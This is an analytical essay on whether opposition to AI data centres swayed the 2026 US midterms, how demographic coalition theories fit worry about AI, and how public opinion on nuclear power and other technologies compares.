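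Pre-election surveys that ranked issues consistently placed data centres low. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to them, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy as a concern, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

### When data centres were on the ballot

When voters could decide on data centres directly, they voted as they had told pollsters they would. By one tally, 41 local measures to restrict data centres or related projects were on ballots in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in 40. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio alone had 21 measures. Counts vary, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives 44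 approvals. Some of the measures were outright bans, while others only advised officials to act.

Across all the measures, 77% of voters sided with restriction, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), almost the same as the 76% in NBC's exit poll who opposed a new data centre in their community. The 77% may overstate opposition in a typical town, since residents had organised to propose more than half of the measures. Voters backed restriction even though technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate by a group opposed to data centres. The group has an interest in a high estimate, but the result would be striking even if the ratio were much lower.

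Voters weigh many issues when they choose a candidate, so it is much harder to tell whether data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress than to interpret a referendum on a single issue.

### Races between candidates

Democrats campaigned as if the issue would help them. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, KSL reports, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these by more than three to one. In the Ohio Senate race, Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won by 50% to 45.1%. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran advertisements against "Data Center Darline" and unseated the Republican senator Darline Graham. Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium, beat Abbott in Texas despite his change of position. In New Jersey's second congressional district, the Republican Jeff Van Drew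 lost after a fight over a local data centre. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) treats that race as a sign of the issue's strength.

A list of victories is weak evidence, however, because Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. Trump's approval rating in the exit poll was 38%, about three-quarters of voters were dissatisfied or angry with the direction of the country, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterms. These conditions also helped Democrats who never mentioned data centres.

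Newsweek tried to be more systematic and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost, or 87%, had records that favoured AI. This would be evidence that favouring AI hurt them only if the share were lower among Republicans who kept their seats, and Newsweek doesn't give that figure. Republicans in Congress lean towards the industry on average. If, say, 80% of all House Republicans had records that favoured AI, about 12 of the 15 losers would too, even if AI had no effect on the results.

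The August survey took a better approach, using regression to hold party, ideology and demographic traits constant. Among people who opposed data centres in their community, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Most of that gap must exist because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, but opponents were still more likely to back Democrats after these controls.

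But the survey measured intentions, not votes, and it interviewed people only once. Someone who had already turned against Trump might have come to oppose data centres because he praises them. Anger about the cost of living could also have turned the same people against both. Talking Points Memo's headline says the backlash "helped Democrats win", but a survey from August can't establish that.

Most Republicans also seem to have set the issue aside when they voted. CBS News reports that most voters who identified as Republicans in the exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

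### Voters who live next door

The strongest evidence that AI moved votes comes from people who live very close to a data centre. Hindustan Times' *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats*, an analysis by *The Economist*, matched almost 150,000 respondents from the magazine's weekly YouGov surveys with their nearest site. To account for possible differences between people near data centres and everyone else, the analysts built a model that predicted each respondent's vote from traits such as age, race and education. Until May 2026, living near a data centre made little difference. After that, support for Democrats rose from 54% to 61% among people within 2 kilometres of one, and from 53% to 55% nationally.

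Comparing two changes in this way is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (61 − 54) − (55 − 53) = 5 points

The national rise is an estimate of what would have happened near data centres without them. Subtracting it removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole country, such as Trump's unpopularity. The method fails if something else changed near data centres at the same time. For example, Democrats may have advertised more there, since they had good reason to. The 5 points would then measure the combined effect of the data centres and the advertising, which is still an effect of the issue.

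Former Trump voters account for much of the shift. Within 2 kilometres of a data centre, about 17% of those who voted for Trump in 2024 now planned to vote for a Democrat, compared with 6% of his voters elsewhere. The respondents were volunteers from an opt-in panel, but careless respondents are unlikely to be more common near data centres than elsewhere, and even less likely to have become more common there in May.

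The effect is large among people who live that close to a data centre, but they are too few to change the national vote much. Even if they made up one voter in 20, a 5-point shift among them would add only a quarter of a point to the Democrats' national share. For the same reason, neighbours of data centres probably did not decide the Ohio Senate race. Brown won by 4.9 points, so about 2.5% of voters would have had to switch from him to Husted to change the result. If data centres moved 5% of their neighbours to Brown, half of Ohio's voters would have to live within 2 kilometres of one to account for that many switches. Ohio has more than 250 data centres, but the land within 2 kilometres of 250 sites would be less than 3% of the state. If the issue did decide the race, it must have swayed people further away, through their electricity bills or Brown's advertisements, and nobody has yet measured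 that.

Whether or not concern about AI moved votes, the election changed what politicians say. Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by a security consultancy, found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races had been called supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. The 32 almost certainly include several Republicans. The day after the election, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to back a nationwide moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). If more Republicans join him, both parties will give voters much the same message about data centres, while Trump's opposition to a wider slowdown continues to divide them on AI itself.

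## Do demographic theories of political coalitions explain who worries about AI?

Demographic theories of political coalitions explain a good deal about how people vote, but little about who worries about AI. Sociologists and political scientists have long argued that parties draw lasting support from particular social groups, and some have used the sizes of those groups to forecast elections. But Americans in groups that vote very differently worry about AI about equally, and since 2021 concern has risen in almost every group at once.

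### Old conflicts that organisations keep alive

Lipset and Rokkan (1967), in *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, traced western Europe's parties to four conflicts, which they called cleavages. The building of nation-states set central governments against regions with their own language or religion, and against the churches, especially over who would run the schools. Industrialisation set landowners against factory owners, and workers against employers.

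A clash of interests wasn't enough to produce a party. Farmers wanted to sell at high prices and buy at low ones, but they formed parties only where cultural hostility between country and city had made the economic conflict more bitter. A new movement also had to pass four thresholds. The authorities had to tolerate protest, the movement's supporters had to get the vote, it had to win seats (alone or inside an older party), and an election victory had to bring real power. The movements that lasted kept their followers by giving them their own schools, trade unions, sports clubs and newspapers.

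Lipset and Rokkan concluded that the party systems of the 1960s still reflected, with few exceptions, the conflicts of the 1920s. Most voters were choosing among parties older than themselves. Lybeck (1985), in *Is the Lipset-Rokkan Hypothesis Testable?*, argued that Lipset and Rokkan had framed this "freezing" claim so that no evidence could test it, and Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages*, say it turned out to be wrong. Hooghe and Marks still accept the underlying idea that gender, education and work can nudge people in a political direction even if they pay little attention to politics.

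On this theory, worry about AI will last if it becomes part of a conflict that already has organisations behind it. The most obvious is the conflict between workers and employers, where unions could take up the fear of job losses. But surveys don't show two clear sides. White-collar and blue-collar workers are about equally likely to expect AI to cut jobs, and only households with incomes above $200,000 are clearly less likely than others to expect harm from it. The rest are a large, mixed majority with no workplace, church or union in common.

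Disputes over data centres look more like the old conflicts between regions and central government, since residents are resisting a building that national companies want. Lipset and Rokkan also ranked conflicts by how easily people can settle them. People tend to settle quarrels over prices, wages or land by bargaining, while quarrels over right and wrong divide them into entrenched, hostile camps. Data centre disputes can mostly be settled by bargaining, because the company can offer cheaper electricity or build elsewhere. Opponents won nearly all of November's local votes, but this theory gives no reason to expect their anger to last if the company makes a good offer.

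### Values that people form when young

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart expected lasting change to come from differences between generations. In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), he argued that people give most attention to important needs that are still unmet, and tend to keep the priorities they formed when young. Europeans who had grown up with war and shortages would therefore go on caring most about prices and order, while those who had grown up in the prosperity after 1945 would take security for granted and care more about self-expression.

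Inglehart tested his theory with surveys in six countries from early 1970. Interviewers asked people to pick the two most desirable of four goals: maintaining order, giving people more say in political decisions, fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. He later called people who chose order and prices "materialists" and people who chose the other two "post-materialists". Depending on the country, materialists made up 30% to 43% of the sample and post-materialists 8% to 17%, and young people were much more likely than old people to be post-materialists. He forecast that younger middle-class voters would move left, while workers, anxious to protect recent gains, would become potential recruits for conservative parties.

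In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, Inglehart (2008) tested the forecast against 35 years of surveys. Recessions and inflation had made every cohort more materialist for a while, but each had moved back, and none had become more materialist with age. In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered post-materialists four to one in the six countries, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly ahead. However, the two youngest cohorts were no more post-materialist than those just before them. He attributed this to stagnant incomes, welfare cuts and youth unemployment, and expected the shift to post-materialism to end once the last pre-war cohorts had died, unless life became more secure again.

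If worry about AI came from values like these, it would be strongest in rich countries, differ between cohorts and change slowly within each one. The pattern across countries fits fairly well. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in Britain, Germany and the United States were much keener to put safety ahead of innovation than people in India and China, which Inglehart described in 2008 as still in a phase of rising materialism. South Africans' views, however, were close to Americans'. Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026) has a different explanation for China's result, that people there trust their elites to share the gains because living standards have risen so fast since 1979.

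The theory does much worse within the United States. Concern among under-30s rose 16 points in two years, far too fast to reflect values that people form early and keep. Young adults are unusually worried about the environment, as Inglehart would expect, but also about jobs, which are a matter of material security.

The value profiles in Flanders and Nungsari's study explained only about 1% of the variance in opinions about AI. The profile most favourable to AI, secular and liberal about private life, was probably the closest to Inglehart's post-materialists, though a theory of post-materialist worry would predict the opposite. Both findings weaken the possible defence that young people's values were stable all along and that AI only recently gave them something to react to.

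### The majority that was supposed to emerge

The best-known demographic forecast in American politics is *The Emerging Democratic Majority*, by the journalist John Judis and the political scientist Ruy Teixeira. They compared it to a 1969 book in which Kevin Phillips, a Nixon administration aide, foresaw the conservative era that began with Ronald Reagan's victory in 1980. The two books were about realignment, a lasting change in both which coalition dominates politics and how citizens judge it.

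Judis and Teixeira (2002), in *Majority Rules*, an article adapted from the book, said the country was moving "slowly, but inexorably" towards the Democrats because groups that supported them were growing. Ethnic minorities had been about a tenth of voters in 1972 and almost a fifth in 2000, and could be a quarter by 2010. Democrats could "count on" about 75% of their votes. Professionals, such as teachers, nurses and engineers, had grown from about 7% of the workforce in the 1950s to more than 15%. They had backed Nixon by 61% to 38% in 1960, but favoured Democrats by an average of 52% to 40% in the four elections to 2000. The numbers of single working women and women with degrees were also growing.

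Forecasts of this kind rest on a simple identity:

party's vote = Σ (group's share of voters × party's support in that group)

Judis and Teixeira identified 263 "ideopolis" counties, which had a lot of high technology or a leading research university nearby. By their figures, these counties cast 44% of the vote in 2000, and Al Gore won 54% of it, compared with 44% elsewhere. Weighting his support in each group of counties by its share of the vote gives 0.44 × 54 + 0.56 × 44 = 48.4%, which is what he won nationally.

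A forecaster changes each group's share of voters and usually keeps its support for each party the same. Suppose a party is supported by 70% of a growing group, which makes up 20% of voters, and by 45% of everyone else. It wins 14 + 36 = 50% of the vote. Twenty years later the group makes up 30% of voters, so if nobody's preferences change, the party should win 21 + 31.5 = 52.5%. But if its support in the group has fallen from 70% to 60%, it wins only 18 + 31.5 = 49.5%, and loses.

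The party gained 2.5 points from the group's growth and lost 3 from its change of loyalty. As the group grows, each point of support the party loses within it lowers the party's overall vote share by more. Small changes among everyone else matter even more, because they are still 70% of voters. A 4-point drop in their support would lower the party's overall share by 2.8 points, more than it gained from the group's growth.

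### What happened between 2008 and 2024

The forecast looked right in 2008, when Barack Obama won with largely the coalition that Judis and Teixeira had described and ethnic minorities were already 26% of voters. But Democrats lost 63 House seats in 2010, and their share of the white working-class vote in House races fell from 44% in 2006 to 34% in 2014.

The growing groups then shifted toward Donald Trump. Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, analysed Pew's validated voters, who said they had voted and appeared in official turnout records. The table shows the percentage of each group that voted for Trump.

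| Voters | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 55 | 55 |
| Black | 8 | 15 |
| Hispanic | 36 | 48 |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 30 | 40 |

The Asian samples are small, so that shift could be chance. The Hispanic shift is much harder to dismiss.

White voters were 71% of the electorate in 2024, and about 43% of them backed Kamala Harris, which gave her about 30.5 points of the national vote. The other 17.5 points of her 48% came from the remaining 29% of voters, so about 60% of them supported her. If she had won the 75% that Judis and Teixeira counted on, she would have won about 52% of the vote and probably the presidency.

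Few of these voters had changed their minds about the parties. Hartig and colleagues attribute most of the shift to changes in who voted. Hispanic people who voted in 2020 but not in 2024 had favoured Joe Biden by 69% to 31%, while those who voted in 2024 but not in 2020 favoured Trump by 60% to 37%. So a group's vote can shift a great deal even if most of its members keep the same party preference, because different members vote.

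### What the forecasters conceded

In *The Emerging Republican Advantage*, Judis (2015) withdrew his 2008 claim that Democrats had an enduring majority. He predicted instead that Republicans' edge would probably last, because they were gaining among people with a four-year degree but no postgraduate one, whose share of the electorate was growing. Republicans had won this group by 54% to 44% in the 2014 House elections. They went on to win the presidency twice in the decade after the essay, but not with these voters, who favored Harris in 2024.

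Teixeira blames the party more than the method. In WBUR's *How Democrats squandered their 'emerging majority'* (2025), he says the book warned Democrats to keep a strong share of the white working-class vote, and that they ignored the warning after Obama's re-election in 2012. He thinks the party then adopted the cultural priorities of liberal graduates and drove working-class voters away.

Talking Points Memo's *Is The Myth Of 'The Emerging Democratic Majority' Dead?* defends the book as more a study of trends than a set of predictions, and argues that its title and supporters oversimplified it. The defence is right about group sizes, since minorities reached a quarter of the electorate on schedule and 29% by 2024. The 2002 article also warned that Democrats could lose white working-class voters, or professionals, or votes to the Green Party.

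But the forecast clearly predicted that one party would dominate for years, and it didn't allow for Hispanic voters moving away from that party. It was right about the sizes of the groups but wrong about their loyalties, and predicting votes requires both. Population change is slow and easy to project, but loyalties are harder to project because they depend on what parties do, which isn't in census data.

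Loyalties may also shift. The election analyst Sean Trende, quoted by the conservative research group Capital Research Center, argues that all party coalitions fall apart because governing forces a party to choose between its members. The Republicans' new coalition may be an example. Jain (2025) argued in *The unraveling of Trump's 2024 coalition* that it was already breaking up 13 months after the election.

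### How graduates and non-graduates changed places

The division that did last is the education realignment, in which graduates and non-graduates moved towards opposing parties. In 2024 Harris won graduates by 57% to 41% and people with postgraduate degrees by 65% to 33%. Trump won non-graduates by 56% to 42%, twice his lead in 2016. The divide is wide among white voters, narrower among Hispanic voters and absent among Black voters. The Liberal Patriot's *A Final, Comprehensive Look at How Trump Won in 2024* reports that Pew and AP VoteCast found little change among white graduates between 2020 and 2024, while the data firm Catalist found a 7-point swing to Trump.

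Inglehart forecast the direction in 1971, but the cause is still in dispute. Some political scientists think that leaders took clear sides on race after 1964 and voters followed them. The political scientist Kyle Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 18* (2026) that voters' own choices mattered at least as much. Once the parties' positions became clear, people moved to the party that already matched their views. The economist Arnold Kling disagrees with both accounts. He says in *Comments on Kyle Saunders* that most people have a social identity rather than a political one, and that voters in 1960 thought of themselves as Irish or Italian, for example, rather than as labour or capital.

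All three accounts imply that education should divide people over AI by now. Graduates lean Democratic and Democrats worry more, so graduates should worry more. Democrats are almost twice as likely as Republicans to have a degree, and in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll the share who were very concerned about AI was 21 points higher among Democrats. If party alone mattered and the parties were the same size, about 42% of graduates and 36% of non-graduates would be very concerned, but the actual shares were almost equal. Something else may be making graduates less worried, perhaps the benefits they get from AI at work, though a single poll can't reliably distinguish a 6-point gap from a 1-point gap.

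Graduates and non-graduates have such similar views on AI that a growing share of graduates would barely change overall opinion. Suppose graduates grew from 35% to 45% of adults, which would take a decade or more, and nobody changed their mind. Strong concern about AI would rise by 0.1 points, because 39% of graduates are strongly concerned, compared with 38% of other adults. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good would fall by 0.7 points, because graduates are 7 points less likely to expect this. By contrast, that share rose by at least 10 points in both groups in the year to March 2026.

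### Does AI draw a new line through both parties?

Some writers think that AI will create a division of its own. Saunders pictures American voters on a chart with economic views running from left to right and social views from top to bottom. In 1960 the line that best separated the parties was nearly vertical, because they divided over economics. It has since turned by about 90 degrees (he stresses that the angle is an illustration, not an estimate). It now separates "cosmopolitans", who are socially liberal and mostly graduates, from "populists", who are socially conservative and mostly not. He argues that AI cuts across this line at a right angle and splits both parties:

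| | Against AI | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, the unions | The investor Reid Hoffman, Representative Ritchie Torres |
| Republicans | Senator Josh Hawley, the strategist Steve Bannon | Vice-President JD Vance, the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel |

One theory is that a populist alliance runs from Sanders to Bannon. Its members share enemies and much of their language about corporate power, surveillance and lost jobs. The Trump administration has also given populists on the right a grievance. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) argues that the president's order on AI favours economic elites at the expense of consumer protection, contrary to the populism that brought many voters to his party. The writer Jasmine Sun uses the term "AI populism" for the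 view that AI is an elite project to resist, however useful the tools are. In jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots*, she finds this view in local campaigns against data centres and in artists' efforts to identify AI-made work.

The alliance's main weakness is that its members agree on whom to blame but not on the remedy. Saunders points out that Lina Khan, who led federal competition policy under Joe Biden, tried to stop technology companies from merging. Hawley instead concentrates on the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, and on banning TikTok. A moratorium on data centres comes closest to a shared remedy, since Hawley now backs a nationwide one and Democrats in New York and Texas had already taken up the idea.

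Jobs are a less promising basis for a left–right alliance. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, thinks Republicans are less likely than Democrats to adopt a populist line against AI over employment. The journalist Brian Merchant argues, in a passage that Precariat Musings quotes, that "AI populism" is simply populism directed at the latest example of an unfair economy. If he is right, other grievances already unite these people, and AI would add little to their alliance.

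Kling's objection to Saunders is more fundamental because it concerns voters rather than politicians. He thinks that only college-educated Democrats, whose degrees AI threatens to devalue, care intensely about it, and that they have added it to their existing causes. Saunders had warned that his chart described elites, and in *AIPolitics 19* he concedes that among voters the existing coalitions are absorbing the issue and that his headline about a new division went too far.

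His own figures support the concession. In spring 2026, 20% of Democrats viewed AI favourably and 56% unfavourably, while Republicans were split 33% to 33%. If views on AI were unrelated to party, both parties would have split the same way. Bloom and Makridis also found a party divide emerging. Party differences in AI use at work disappear once education is taken into account, but by early 2026 a 4.2-point gap had opened between the parties in fear of losing a job to technology, after years with no clear difference.

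Kling's explanation is weaker than his conclusion. Saunders notes that older Democrats are more hostile to AI than younger ones, whose degrees are arguably more at risk. Strong opposition is not confined to graduates either. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed half their city council over a data centre, and most Republicans oppose having one nearby.

Both men have made testable predictions. Kling expects delegates at the 2028 Democratic convention to boo anyone who speaks up for AI. Saunders names two events that could spread the division from elites to voters: a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points that people clearly blame on AI, and a widening revolt over data centres. He says that if either happens and voters still haven't divided over AI within an election cycle or two, the division was only a dispute among donors. The revolt has widened since he wrote, but in November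 most Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted Republican.

### The case for a pro-AI majority

Supporters of AI also have coalition plans. City Journal, a conservative magazine, proposes one based on work by the polling firm Echelon Insights, which divided Americans into seven "tribes" by their views on 13 industries. The table shows the four tribes in the plan, with their net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable views).

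| Tribe | Share of voters (%) | Net favourability of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive Deployers | 13 | +84 |
| Center-Right Abundance | 17 | +56 |
| Center-Left Abundance | 12 | −6 |
| Passive Youth | 18 | Sceptical, but not deeply opposed |

City Journal counts the first three groups as 42% of voters and proposes winning over Passive Youth to reach a majority. It would appeal to them by arguing that AI gives the most help to people who start furthest behind. In one large study, customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour, and the least experienced resolved 34% more.

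The sum counts every member of a tribe as a supporter, which repeats the main error of demographic forecasts. A net rating of +84 means that at most 92% of the tribe are favourable, and +56 means at most 78%. The two enthusiastic tribes supply at most 0.13 × 92 + 0.17 × 78 = 25 points, not 30. City Journal says a majority doesn't require converting AI's committed opponents. If nobody in the other three tribes favoured AI, reaching 50% would require support from 83% of Center-Left Abundance and Passive Youth combined, and at most 47% of Center-Left Abundance favour AI today. If a fifth of the other three tribes favour AI anyway, the requirement falls to 56%, which is difficult but conceivable.

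These tribes are also less stable than the groups in the 2002 forecast, because Echelon defined them by opinions, which can change quickly, and not by lasting traits such as Hispanic ethnicity. City Journal itself reports that opposition to local data centres rose by more than 30 points in under a year.

It is also unclear whether evidence about productivity will persuade people. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told The Atlantic (*The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly*, 2026) that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners, based on the past 20 years of technology. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey paper by Borwein, Magistro and their colleagues, treats beliefs about winners and losers as the deciding factor in whether AI becomes a partisan issue. People of any age, income or education can hold those beliefs. City Journal's argument most needs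 Passive Youth to change theirs, but young adults have been growing more worried about AI.

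## Who opposed earlier technologies, and did the opposition last?

Public opposition to some earlier technologies lasted for decades. From 1983 to 2011, every poll in one long-running series found a majority of Americans against building more nuclear power plants, but support has since recovered. Genetically modified (GM) food, made from crops whose genes scientists have altered directly, still worried people of all political views two decades after it went on sale. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, never became a public dispute. Women saw more risk than men in all three fields, but the effects of age, education and party varied.

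### Nuclear power since the 1950s

Americans began with high hopes for nuclear power. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, a history based on the Roper Center's polling archive, reports that in 1957 only 14% doubted that people would use it wisely. By 1964, 28% thought it would be a curse for mankind, while 45% expected a benefit.

The table shows responses to two questions from 1976 onwards, in percentages. The figures on building more plants come from ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011), and the figures on a plant in people's own area come from Gallup.

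| Date | Favour more plants | Oppose more plants | Oppose a plant in their area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 61 | 22 | 45 |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 44 | 43 | 60 |
| November 1980 | 47 | 47 | – |
| April 1983 | 27 | 65 | – |
| May–June 1986, after Chernobyl | 19 | 78 | 73 |
| 1990 | 22 | 76 | – |
| Spring 2001 | 37 | 59 | 63 |
| 2007–08 | 44 | 53 | 59 |
| April 2011, after Fukushima | 33 | 64 | – |
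| March 2026 | – | – | 53 |

(The Harris polling firm worked on the first question until 1980 but not afterwards, and Gallup reworded the second between 1986 and 2001.)

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the news frightened people across the country. Nuclear power lost less support because of the accident than the table suggests. In 1976, supporters of new plants led opponents by 39 points. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, which reviewed more than forty polls, puts the lead at 26 points shortly before the accident, 1 point just after it and 12 points by January 1980. The lead had therefore shrunk by 13 points before the accident, and by January 1980 it had shrunk by another 14.

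Opposition to a nearby plant also predated the accident. Harris found 56% opposed in October 1978, and a poll soon after the accident found virtually the same share. Only 15% to 20% wanted to shut every plant permanently.

The biggest fall came later, with no accident to explain it. Between November 1980 and April 1983, support for new plants dropped from 47% to 27%. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* attributes the delay to the energy crisis of 1979, the year of the revolution in Iran. By 1982 energy was off the public agenda, and people saw no need for new plants. De Kirby and Nordhaus's *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, also links the long swings in opinion to how scarce people think energy is. Both publications advise supporters of nuclear power on how to win people over, so they may play down accidents, but the timing supports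 their explanation.

The change of pollster may exaggerate the fall in support. The sociologist Eugene Rosa uses a different series in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001) and describes the public as merely ambivalent until Chernobyl. However, that series asked about new plants as a way of "dealing with the energy crisis", and people support nuclear power more when a question gives them a reason to. The actual trend probably lies between the two series.

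The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 had a more lasting effect. Support for new plants fell from 28% four days after the accident to 19% three weeks later, and had recovered only to 22% by 1990. But most of the decline came before the accident. Support fell 42 points between 1976 and May 1986, and 35 of those points had been lost by January 1985.

Accidents increased demand for regulation more quickly. According to Gallup, 40% of Americans in 1976 wanted nuclear plants to cut back operations until stricter rules were in place. The share rose to 66% after Three Mile Island, fell to 55% in 1980 and returned to 66% after Chernobyl.

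Public opposition alone didn't stop the nuclear industry, because utilities stopped ordering reactors first. *Turning the tide of public opinion on nuclear power* reports that American utilities ordered close to 40 reactors a year in 1973–74, and that officials expected 1,000 to be running by 2000. Rosa reports that the last order came in 1978, five years before the table's first majority against new plants. Rising construction costs and cheap fossil fuels hurt the industry regardless of public opinion. The number of reactors peaked at 111 in 1990.

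### How support recovered

In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at Fukushima in Japan, and strong opposition to new nuclear plants in the United States reached 47%, double its 2008 level. Researchers who have surveyed Americans every year since 2006 also report in Innovation News Network that support fell significantly.

Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* tracks whether Americans favour using nuclear energy for electricity. Support was 57% in 1994 and 62% in 2010. A majority opposed it only in 2016, when fuel was cheap, five years after Fukushima. By 2025 support was back at 61%.

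Support for building plants has recovered too. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that it rose from 43% to 59% in five years, with gains of 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Generational replacement is far too slow to explain this, so many people must have changed their minds.

Fear of scarcity doesn't explain this recovery well. Gallup found that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the supply and cost of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear power was rising. When Pew asked supporters for their main reason, the most common answer (40%) was that nuclear power is clean or low in carbon. Politicians may have helped, since members of both parties in Congress now favour expansion, and voters in both parties tend to shift their opinions in the same direction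 when their leaders agree.

Much of the new support is mild. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found 77% in favour of nuclear energy, but only 30% strongly. (Its figures for and against add up to 100%, so the online survey probably offered no "not sure" answer, which would make its figure for support higher than Gallup's.) In Bisconti's 2025 survey, showing people one graph of how reliably nuclear plants run raised strong support from 29% to 44% within the same interview. People who change their answer that easily could change it back after an accident.

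### Who opposes a nuclear plant, and who opposes a data centre

In March 2026, Gallup asked the same 1,000 adults about building a nuclear plant in their area and about building a data centre for AI. The table shows the percentage who opposed each.

| Group | Nuclear plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 38 | 68 |
| Women | 67 | 76 |
| White | 49 | 73 |
| Non-white | 58 | 69 |
| Ages 18–34 | 47 | 74 |
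| 35–54 | 49 | 73 |
| 55 and over | 59 | 69 |
| College graduates | 52 | 72 |
| High school or less | 51 | 70 |
| Republicans | 43 | 63 |
| Democrats | 57 | 75 |
| Income under $50,000 | 56 | 71 |
| $100,000 and over | 45 | 67 |
| All adults | 53 | 71 |

Sex divides people over nuclear power far more than any other trait here. The gap between men and women is 29 points, compared with 8 for data centres. It has not closed as support has recovered. In 2011 women were 20 points more likely than men to oppose new plants, and in 2025 they were 30 points less likely to favour them. In an earlier Pew survey of 20 places around the world, men favoured nuclear power more than women did in 18.

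An American study found that women who were physical scientists saw more risk in nuclear technologies than their male colleagues did, so ignorance of science doesn't seem to explain the difference between women and men.

Party matters less, and it matters less for nuclear power than for other sources of energy. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found Republicans 10 points more likely than Democrats to want more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with gaps of 49 points over solar and 59 over wind. Education makes almost no difference in either column of the table.

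Views formed by one generation around the 1970s explain at best part of the age pattern. *Turning the tide* attributes the turn against nuclear power to young people who came of age in the late 1960s without having known a world war or economic insecurity. That generation is now in its late seventies, and if its members had kept their views, older people would be the most opposed today, as they are in Gallup's figures. But Gallup's 12-point gap between youngest and oldest is barely larger than chance could produce, and other polls don't show the pattern. Bisconti found few differences by age, and Pew found that 75% of Republicans over 65 favoured more plants, compared with 61% of those under 30.

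### The white men who saw little risk

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) is among the best-known studies of sex differences in attitudes to technology. Interviewers telephoned 1,512 Americans in the winter of 1992–93 and asked them to rate the health risks of 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, pesticides and sunbathing, from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk). White women gave higher ratings than white men on every hazard, while the ratings of non-white men and non-white women differed significantly only on stress. Researchers call the difference between white men and everyone else the "white male effect".

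Flynn and his colleagues then looked for the white men responsible. They removed the white men with the lowest ratings, one at a time, until the average of those left matched the average of everyone else. This took 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%. (Later papers, such as *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, put the share at about 30%.)

The 246 men were better educated, richer and more conservative than the rest of the sample, but no older or younger. They also trusted the people in charge of technology more. For example, 63% trusted the experts who build, run and regulate nuclear plants, compared with 40% of the others. Half of them disagreed that local residents should be able to close a badly run plant, compared with a quarter of the others.

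The 40% figure is partly a product of the method. If a group has a low average, removing enough of its lowest scorers will always raise that average to everyone else's, so the result doesn't show that these men are a distinct type. The comparison also left 124 women and non-white men with equally low ratings among "everyone else". A fairer measure is the share of each group that gave such low ratings. By the paper's figures, this was 40% of white men, 15% of white women, 16% of non-white men and 6% of non-white women, so the effect is real, but most white men were not part of it.

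A regression supports this, since being a white man still predicted low ratings after the researchers controlled for education, income, politics, age and several other traits. On its own, being a white man explained about 11% of the variance (a correlation of 0.33, squared), more than all 12 traits together explained in Travis M.'s survey of concern about AI.

Flynn and colleagues doubted a biological cause, since biology should separate non-white men and women as well. With only 214 non-white respondents, however, they could have missed a modest gap. They suggested that white men see less danger in the world because they control and benefit from so much of it, though they could not test this with their survey. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues later proposed another explanation in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, that these men were protecting their values.

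### Cultural cognition and nanotechnology

Kahan calls this cultural cognition, the tendency to judge how dangerous an activity is by whether it fits the values of one's group. People more easily believe that behaviour they admire is safe and behaviour they dislike is harmful. The idea builds on Mary Douglas's cultural theory of risk and places people on two scales.

The first scale runs from individualists, who want people to fend for themselves, to communitarians, who put the group first. The second runs from hierarchists, who accept differences of rank, to egalitarians, who don't. According to the theory, individualists play down the risks of technology because admitting them would justify restricting markets, and hierarchists do so because warnings about risk challenge people in authority. Egalitarians and communitarians more readily believe the warnings because they already blame industry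 for inequality and selfishness.

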